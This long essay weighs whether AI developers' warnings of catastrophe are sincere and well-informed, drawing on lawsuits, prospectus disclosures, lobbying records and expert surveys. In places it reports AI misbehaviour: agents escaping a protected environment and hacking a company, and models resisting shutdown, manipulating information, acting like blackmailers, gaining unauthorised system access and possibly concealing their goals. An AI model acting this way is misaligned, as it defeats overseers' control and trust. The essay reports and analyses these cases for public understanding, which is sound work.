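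The fullest use of the warnings so far is a complaint that four nonprofit groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) first describes how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environment and hacked another company, along with other incidents involving an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's share prospectus.

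The nonprofits use these statements as evidence of the danger and to show that the companies had notice of it. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, adding that science and independent experts support the companies' claims. That addition is sensible because the case for danger then doesn't rest on the executives' competence alone. A few paragraphs later, the nonprofits allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (CBS News, 2026) likewise reports the claim that the companies are "knowingly" building technology with catastrophic risks.

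Some of the quotations are weaker than they look. Altman's date from 2015 and 2016, and Musk's from 2014 and 2023. The complaint also omits "I think" and "sort of" from Altman's end-of-the-world remark. Amodei never defined "really, really badly", so the complaint says that the threat includes a large-scale biological attack, citing a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the 25% figure. Zuckerberg said only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping control of it. A defence lawyer could use each of these points, but none helps much against the more explicit statements of 2026.

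An executive's warning may show that a practice is dangerous and that the company knew it, but the plaintiffs' larger difficulty is showing that some law forbids it. The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they name five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. When Bot Mutiny published the article on 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

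In another suit, reported in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The hearsay rule would hardly matter in that case. If one executive's essay proposes a joint slowdown and another's reply accepts it, the words themselves are the alleged agreement, whether or not what they say about the danger is true.

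### Tobacco, Exxon and the missing secret

Advocates often compare AI developers with the tobacco industry. In 1954, American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They disputed the link for decades while their own staff took it seriously. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy: "Doubt is our product." In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler relied on a huge number of internal documents in finding that the companies had broken the racketeering law by defrauding the public about the dangers of smoking.

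The other common comparison is with the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared forecasts that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. The average forecast was for warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. They also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match with what happened. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, while those NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66%. Exxon's leaders, meanwhile, were telling the public that climate models were too uncertain to rely on.

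In both cases the companies publicly denied what they privately knew, and most of the plaintiffs' work went into exposing this. AI leaders have stated their fears on podcasts and personal websites, so plaintiffs can prove what they believe without years of fighting over documents. In Florida's complaint, for example, the state alleges the defendants' public statements on its own knowledge, but everything else only "upon information and belief".

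The same openness makes it harder to prove concealment. A plaintiff who accuses Amodei of hiding the risk of catastrophe has to account for the long essays he has repeatedly written about it. The tobacco cases relied heavily on concealment. American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the US Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law blocked many claims that companies should have warned smokers more, but it let claims of deliberate fraud go ahead.

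Public warnings don't excuse everything, though. A lonely user won't learn from an essay about engineered viruses that a chatbot may feed his delusions, and Irwin's lawyers allege that OpenAI gave consumers no warning at all. Readers of an essay about catastrophe also can't opt out of the risk, as a smoker can after reading the warning on a packet.

Exxon's scientists also made forecasts that others could later check against measured temperatures, and the AI companies have no such forecasts. The study shows that Exxon had real knowledge. Altman's and Amodei's statements show only what they believe, so a court would need other evidence to decide whether they are right.

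A claim of concealment could still succeed if the companies were more pessimistic in private than in public. Coxon says that executives tone down their language for the press. If court-ordered disclosure of internal messages showed leaders discussing a 50% risk in the same month they told reporters 10%, the comparison with tobacco would be much closer.

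## Whether the warnings are sincere

A developer's warning is good evidence of danger only if the speaker believes it. Many people suspect that AI executives don't believe their own warnings, or believe them less than they claim. People usually call this "hype", but the word covers several suspicions, and a fact that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### What the critics suspect

In March 2023 the technology columnist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that AI companies' warnings help sell their products, in a column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". The argument is that a product that might end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so managers who hear about it will worry about being left behind. Buyers are more likely to believe a warning than an ordinary boast, because a warning sounds candid. Critics could also point to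 February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. The decision made headlines around the world. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

By 2026 the companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter to world leaders in which the British politician Darren Jones noted that some people dismissed the September warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of stock market listings.

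In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because rules keep competitors out. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion. If complying with a safety law cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it at that rate, while a startup might spend everything it had. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, similarly accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with models that anyone can download free.

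Sacks later took a position that is harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is fear-mongering. After Coxon resigned, Sacks wanted Anthropic's listing paused until Coxon's claims were investigated, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). In November he argued that the company was racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone. Anthropic might be both exploiting fear and building something dangerous, but in that case the fear has some basis.

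The distraction objection concerns the warnings' effect on public debate. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, four researchers known for an early critique of language models, complained that talk of hypothetical future risks ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They were answering an open letter that called for a pause in AI training, but the complaint applies more strongly to executives. Legislators pass few technology laws in a session, so a law on superintelligence, which might cost developers nothing for a decade, could displace a law on copyright or data that would cost them money this year.

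Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction objection in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read news headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, so the public can apparently hold both worries at once. The experiments can't show whether a legislative committee can do the same, since its members compete for a limited number of hearings. But an executive could be sincere and still draw attention away from copyright, so the objection is a better argument for legislating on both kinds of harm than for disbelieving the speaker.

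### How much a warning should move a listener

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Most walkers would believe a stranger who said the path ahead was flooded, because the stranger gains nothing by lying. Cheap talk is harder to trust when the speaker profits from being believed, as an AI developer might.

A costly signal is an act that someone would consider too great a sacrifice unless they believed the claim. A company that spends millions campaigning for AI safety laws may believe in the danger, or it may expect those laws to ruin its competitors and treat the money as an ordinary investment. The spending shows sincerity only if a company that didn't believe in the danger would have refused to pay.

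The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% belief that the risk from AI is grave, and thinks developers would issue public warnings 80% of the time if it were. How much the warnings should change her belief depends on how often developers would issue them if the risk were not grave.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that look the same to an observer before developers say anything. The risk is grave in 50 of them, and developers warn in 40 of those. If developers also warn in half of the other 950, that adds 475 false alarms, so she hears a warning in 515 worlds. A warning then raises her estimate of the probability of grave risk only from 5% to about 8% (40 out of 515). The likelihood ratio is 1.6, because developers warn in 80% of the worlds where the risk is grave and 50% of the others. If they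 warn in only 10% of the others, there are 95 false alarms, the ratio is 8, and her estimate rises to about 30%.

| Chance of warnings if the risk is not grave | False alarms in 950 safe worlds | Belief after hearing the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 8% |
| 40% | 380 | 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 81% |

People who call the warnings hype and people who take them as a confession mostly disagree about what developers would say if they weren't frightened. Both may agree that frightened developers would speak up, but the sceptics think unfrightened ones would say much the same thing.

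Developers could raise a false alarm by pretending or by making an honest mistake. Suppose the 50% chance of a false alarm consists of 40 points of pretence and 10 of honest error. Proof that the developers are sincere would then remove the 40 points and raise the listener's belief from 8% to 30%. If pretence accounts for only 10 of the 50 points, the same proof leaves 40, and her belief rises to just under 10%. Newport's view seems closer to the second case, since he suspects that ideology has distorted the companies' judgment. Proof that Amodei is sincere would hardly change Newport's mind, because he doubts that Amodei is competent to judge.

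If a warning raises the listener's belief at all, silence has to lower it. On the same figures, with developers warning in 80% of grave worlds and 50% of safe ones, they stay silent in 10 grave worlds and 475 safe ones, so silence would reduce her belief to about 2%. A critic who treats the warnings as marketing, but would have treated silence as a cover-up, as in the tobacco cases, doesn't let the companies' words count as evidence either way. That may be a reasonable opinion of corporate speech in general, but then the critic can't cite the warnings as evidence that the fear is false.

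### Warnings from before the products

Some AI developers warned about the risks before they had a product to sell, when they had less reason to use the warnings as advertising. Altman's 2015 warning came before OpenAI existed. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, told the interviewer Alexander Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. DeepMind had no product then, and Google did not buy it until 2014.

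In a private email to Elon Musk in May 2015, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI began that December, with Musk as a backer.

The executives made these statements before they had chatbots to sell, so it is unlikely that marketing departments invented the fear. They could also have had other motives, since Legg had investors to win over in 2011, and Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money he would soon need. The statements are weaker evidence of sincerity in 2026, because someone can begin with a real fear, find that audiences reward it, and keep talking about it after it has faded.

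### Resignations, and what people risk by speaking

An employee who resigns over safety gives up something that someone faking concern would usually want to keep. The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. A researcher who thought the danger was small would almost certainly have signed.

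Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but he had been there only about two months, and technology companies often give employees no shares until they have stayed a year. He may have given up the prospect of valuable shares but little that he already owned. He also gained an enormous audience. In an interview described on the website The State of AI, he called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing, which he probably would have left out if he were trying to make the best story out of his resignation.

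Resignations show what the people who leave believe. The executives stayed, and they own far more stock than any junior researcher, so Kokotajlo's resignation does not show that Altman's warnings are sincere.

Reports that people are more frightened in private are more direct evidence about the executives. If the executives' warnings were a performance, staff would expect to hear less worry from them in private. Coxon reported hearing more, and Marks found that more senior people were more concerned. That pattern is much more likely if the fear is real than if it is hype. It isn't decisive, partly because a company founded by people who worry about AI will tend to reward worrying, so a manager there might express fear just to impress colleagues.

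The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an experiment in 1966 on how people respond when a speaker seems to argue against his own interest. Students read remarks by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anybody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

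In a 1978 study, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker. Participants read a politician's speech about a company that was polluting a river. Some learned that the speaker's background might have skewed what he knew, and others that he might have wanted to please his audience. When he took a position that this information had not led participants to expect, such as attacking the polluter in front of a pro-business crowd, he seemed less biased and changed more minds.

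These experiments measure persuasion, and a clever liar could exploit the same effect. But they help explain why people react so differently to the same warning. Amodei resembles the criminal who wants stronger courts, arguing against his own interest, if the listener thinks talk of extinction frightens customers away, and an ordinary salesman if the listener thinks it attracts investors. The 1978 study also suggests that the audience matters. Amodei risks little by describing catastrophe to people who already fear it, so what his company tells people when it asks them for money is a better test of his sincerity.

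### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it first sells shares in the United States, on 26 October. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's risk factors section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The section covers many kinds of risk, including losing key staff and a shortage of computing power, so most of it has nothing to do with human survival.

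ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the filing's passage on extinction, a single long sentence that gives no probability or date. According to the passage, concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The passage describes the danger as greatest if such systems are misused, copied, turned into weapons or left to act with a high degree of autonomy.

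Elsewhere Anthropic is more specific about its own technology:

- Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons.
- Its safeguards are "incomplete", and people have already got around some of them.
- Models, including its own, have tried to resist shutdown, hidden or manipulated information, and behaved in ways resembling blackmail.
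- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond the task.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights some less quotable passages that may matter more. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. As models get better at concealing their objectives, the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

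Legal liability gives these statements some weight. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the officers who signed the registration statement over a material falsehood or omission. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a stated opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it. If Anthropic had told investors that it considered the risk of extinction negligible while its chief executive was quoting 25%, they could have had grounds to sue. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic, and even helped its brand, until a prospectus made the company legally liable for what it said.

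That argument is only half right, because companies face liability mainly for understating risks. Investors sue when a company leaves out a risk or presents as hypothetical something that has already happened. They rarely have grounds to sue over a warning about a danger that never arrived, since the warning would have made the shares look worse than they were. Courts also treat clear warnings as a defence when shareholders later complain that optimistic forecasts misled them, so a lawyer's safest course is to list every risk.

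After Hubinger's posts, Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of the filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already proposed wording on 10 September, more than six weeks before the filing. The sentence that Anthropic's lawyers settled on would be true even if every director thought the fear was nonsense, because people inside the organisation had raised the concern. It was about as likely to appear whether or not management believed the warning, so it is little evidence of what they believe. The specific admissions are stronger evidence, because they describe events and test results, and a rival's sales staff could quote them to customers.

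The filing also counts against the view that the warnings are advertising. If the prospect of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic had reason to emphasize it. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. This fits Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for outsiders. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, argues instead that AI's enormous risk combined with its enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter in the prospectus supports her view, because it presents the company as one created largely to secure AI's benefits and avoid its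 dangers. But the letter promotes Anthropic's caution, which can appeal to investors who don't believe extinction is likely.

The warning did not obviously harm Anthropic either. Direct Message News reports that investors bought about $81 billion of shares and that the price rose 17% on the first day. They may have dismissed the sentence as boilerplate, or reasoned that the share price would hardly matter if humanity were extinct. The filing describes catastrophe as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little for anyone but investors and thinks AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

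### Why believers don't stop

Many people find the fact that the executives keep working a more persuasive reason to doubt their sincerity than any theory about marketing. They reason that somebody who really thought his work had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, including his own children, would find another job.

Developers usually reply that stopping wouldn't help. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if her company keeps building AI and 22% if it leaves the work to less careful rivals, she can be terrified of the technology and still keep building it. Altman used the same reasoning in a private email in 2015, so it wasn't invented later to excuse a profitable business.

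But anyone can give this reply, including people who disbelieve the warnings and people who have talked themselves into its truth. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, reproduces a passage arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company sincerely holds them. According to the passage, its leaders think that they alone are sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, and this excuses "decision after decision". If so, their fear is real but doesn't restrain anyone.

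The reply also justifies only keeping up in the race, and a reluctant developer would be expected to do no more than that. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that without it Anthropic will lose to its rivals. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic could answer that keeping up now requires building such AI. But Rijo reports that the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing power, which is about as costly a signal as any company has ever sent that it means to continue.

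Anthropic can't blame its shareholders either. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance their financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A single share held by its founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. If the founders chose to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, the new shareholders could do very little to stop them.

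AI developers have accepted some costs. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, whether or not anyone else slowed down. At the third-quarter rate, six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay costs roughly $800 million. A company that thought the danger imaginary would need another reason to accept that loss, though it would still benefit from better security against theft, one of the delay's stated aims. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the government responded by telling federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products and designating the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, though one that had little to do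 with extinction.

### Lobbying and political money

An executive who keeps developing AI only because her rivals would otherwise win cannot use that reason to oppose a rule that binds every developer. If a law reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% by slowing all developers equally, she should campaign for it. How companies respond to binding rules is therefore a better test of their sincerity than whether they stop alone.

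OpenAI has done poorly on this test. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to license powerful AI models. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, arguing in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In August 2024 it opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans against catastrophe. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. A year later Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws and has more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman gave as an individual, and a sincere person can think that fifty sets of state rules would be a mess. But he was spending heavily to prevent particular safeguards fifteen months before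 he signed a statement that progress should depend on having them.

Anthropic's record is better, with one important exception. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend the same bill so that the state could not penalise developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic was willing to be held responsible after a disaster but resisted giving a regulator the power to act beforehand, which is the purpose of making developers show safety before they proceed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the broader charge that the company's leaders lobbied against strong regulation and quietly walked back safety commitments.

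Since then the company has moved towards supporting stricter rules. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which frontier developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results.

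The framework is a reasonable test of Sacks's theory, because a company seeking protection from competitors would want rules that burden small companies most. Anthropic proposed revenue and spending thresholds that would apply the duties to very large developers, including itself, and exempt a startup with twenty employees. Sacks could reply that the competitor Anthropic fears is a well-funded newcomer about to cross the threshold, or a company that gives away models as good as Anthropic's. He could add that Anthropic already does most of the testing it wants the law to require. Both points are fair, so the proposal only partly distinguishes a company that is sincerely afraid from one that uses warnings to gain an advantage. A proposal that let the agency block Anthropic's own next model, based on evidence Anthropic had to supply, would be a much better test.

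Anthropic's politics have also made it enemies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". If Anthropic only wanted favours from the government, it would probably have chosen a cause that the president's advisers liked.

Some insiders have gone further than their employers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules that might slow every company. Such rules would hold back his own research and reduce the value of any shares he owns, so it would be hard to explain his position as salesmanship.

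### Mixed motives

The early statements, the resignations and the accounts of private fear make it very likely that many senior people at these companies are truly afraid, though the evidence doesn't settle whether all of them are. Some of them, or their employers, have also lobbied against rules that would make them act on that fear.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives in 1983. In the American South, Baptists wanted bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in June 2023, casting some of the people who warn about it as true believers and others, including chief executives, as profiteers. Unlike Yandle's two groups, which were made up of different people, a chief executive can have both motives. Amodei may worry about superintelligence and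 also notice that a reputation for worrying wins customers.

A belief can be both profitable and true, and a person who profits from it can still hold it sincerely. If Amodei believes the danger is real, his motives don't excuse him from taking more care. They are a better reason to distrust his remedies than his warnings. A developer can more easily tailor a policy to its own advantage than invent a danger that its departing employees, and people who had left long before, also describe. When an executive moves from "this could kill everyone" to "so the responsible companies must stay in the lead", the second claim is worth hundreds of billions of dollars to him and needs separate evidence.

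Mixed motives also make some warnings more credible than others. Vague talk of AI's great power can help a company sell its models, but admitting that its safeguards are incomplete, or that it may be losing the ability to measure whether its models are aligned, does not. Those admissions should be taken seriously even if every executive is assumed to be partly advertising.

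## Whether AI developers are in a position to know

Someone can be sincere about a danger and still be badly placed to judge it. When an engineer at a frontier AI developer puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, she is partly judging her own field and partly predicting how governments, armies and the public will behave for years to come. She may be among the best-informed people in her field but no better than a careful newspaper reader at predicting how those groups will behave.

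### What insiders see and what they don't

Staff at AI companies work with new models months before the public does, see test results their employers never publish, and hear about accidents early. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Those researchers had probably watched the ratio rise for some time before the report.

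In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Its central premise is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which insiders are well placed to know. But the signatories found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. In a comment published with the statement, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the pace keeps surprising her however often she revises her predictions. Another commenter, Dawn Song, based her concern on CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. CyberGym is a public benchmark, so outsiders can weigh some of the same evidence.

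Insiders' early access to new models matters most for short forecasts, because a model that staff are testing today may be on sale in a few months. Christiano's estimate of nearly 10% for the coming year depends heavily on what the companies have already built. Early access helps less with an estimate for 2100, which depends mostly on systems that nobody has seen.

Building AI models doesn't teach developers how wars start, or whether governments would shut down datacentres after a smaller disaster. It also gives them no practice in forecasting rare events. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way.

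Limited evidence suggests that people who follow AI closely predict the technology better than society's response to it. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, participants in the project's survey for 2025 were collectively about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue. Not all of them worked at AI companies, so this is only weak evidence about insiders.

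### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when she can't judge the subject herself. He considered five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman also distinguished a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, but may be wrong on the main questions. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will kill everyone, because the outcome isn't known.

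Many AI researchers may not be experts on this question even in the weak sense. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may have made them complacent, or perhaps only people who are already worried read the literature. Either way, someone like Hubinger, who works on alignment full time, knows the arguments far better than a typical machine-learning professor.

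### What long arguments have settled

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thought they could still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections while her own objections go unanswered, she probably knows more. He warned that this is a delicate test, because a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.

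Much of the argument about AI risk isn't technical. Anyone can follow Christiano's reasoning that rewarding agents for results might teach them to seek power, and it would be no better or worse if a philosopher had written it. His position inside a company gives his view extra weight only on premises about the current technology, such as how often models try to hide what they are doing.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has twice arranged long debates about these risks. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 89 experts on particular dangers. From June to October they made forecasts, exchanged reasons and revised their answers, with incentives to be accurate and to explain themselves persuasively. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would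 cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled soon and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

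The same people gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. So the sceptics also took the danger seriously, and much of the disagreement was about how soon it might arrive and whether humanity would survive it.

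For a layperson, these debates were roughly a draw. An insider who finds the case for alarm overwhelming should be able to explain why well-informed sceptics spent two months considering it and weren't persuaded. The sceptics should also be able to explain why they failed to reassure the people who were worried.

### Counting the experts who agree

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of expert opinion, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent who reached the part on extinction saw one of three questions. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second covered only cases where people were unable to control advanced AI, and the third covered the same outcomes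 as the first but only within the next 100 years.

The median answer to the broad question was 5%, the figure Bengio cited. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Insiders' estimates of 10% or more are therefore well above the typical researcher's, but many other researchers share them.

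The median for the question about inability to control AI was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about catastrophes caused by AI advances. It should have been the same or lower, because the broader question includes every catastrophe the narrower one covers. Different people answered each question, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But random groups of researchers should hold similar views, so the wording probably doubled the median.

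*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects like this one among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their answer. The 2022 tournament showed how large framing effects can be. Members of the public gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but the tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

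The more recent *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is some evidence of broad concern, but not an estimate of the risk. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% could want a slowdown as much as one who thinks it is 20%.

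Goldman's main warning about counting experts is that extra opinions may add no evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a listener learns no more from a thousand of them than from the guru alone. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose a researcher would warn of a grave risk 80% of the time if the risk were grave and 20% of the time if it weren't. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a colleague always repeats what the researcher says, the colleague's agreement leaves the ratio at 4. Agreement raises the ratio to 6 if the colleague checks the reasoning and would back the warning 90% of the time when it is right but only 60% of the time when it is wrong. Warnings from two fully independent researchers, each as reliable as the first,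 would have a combined ratio of 16.

Hubinger and Marks are probably more like the colleague who checks, since they know the field and could have contradicted Coxon. But all three had worked at the same company and followed the same debates, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate warnings would be. The 1,171 signatures of July 2026 have the same limitation, and the list doesn't show how many employees read the statement and declined to sign. Hinton and Bengio are more independent because they work outside the companies, but they too have read many of the same arguments.

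In *When experts disagree*, Coady thinks Goldman went too far, because Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and followers can sometimes add evidence. A follower could do so by choosing his guru carefully. If a safety researcher could have worked with anyone and chose to follow Christiano, that choice is some evidence in Christiano's favour, even if the researcher now repeats his views.

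Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since a degree or a prize records the approval of earlier experts. They don't help much here. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, yet LeCun thinks the risk of extinction is negligible. The award shows that all three know how to build AI, but there is no recognised credential for forecasting human extinction. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have much less expertise than their impressive credentials suggest.

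### Pay, and who joins or leaves

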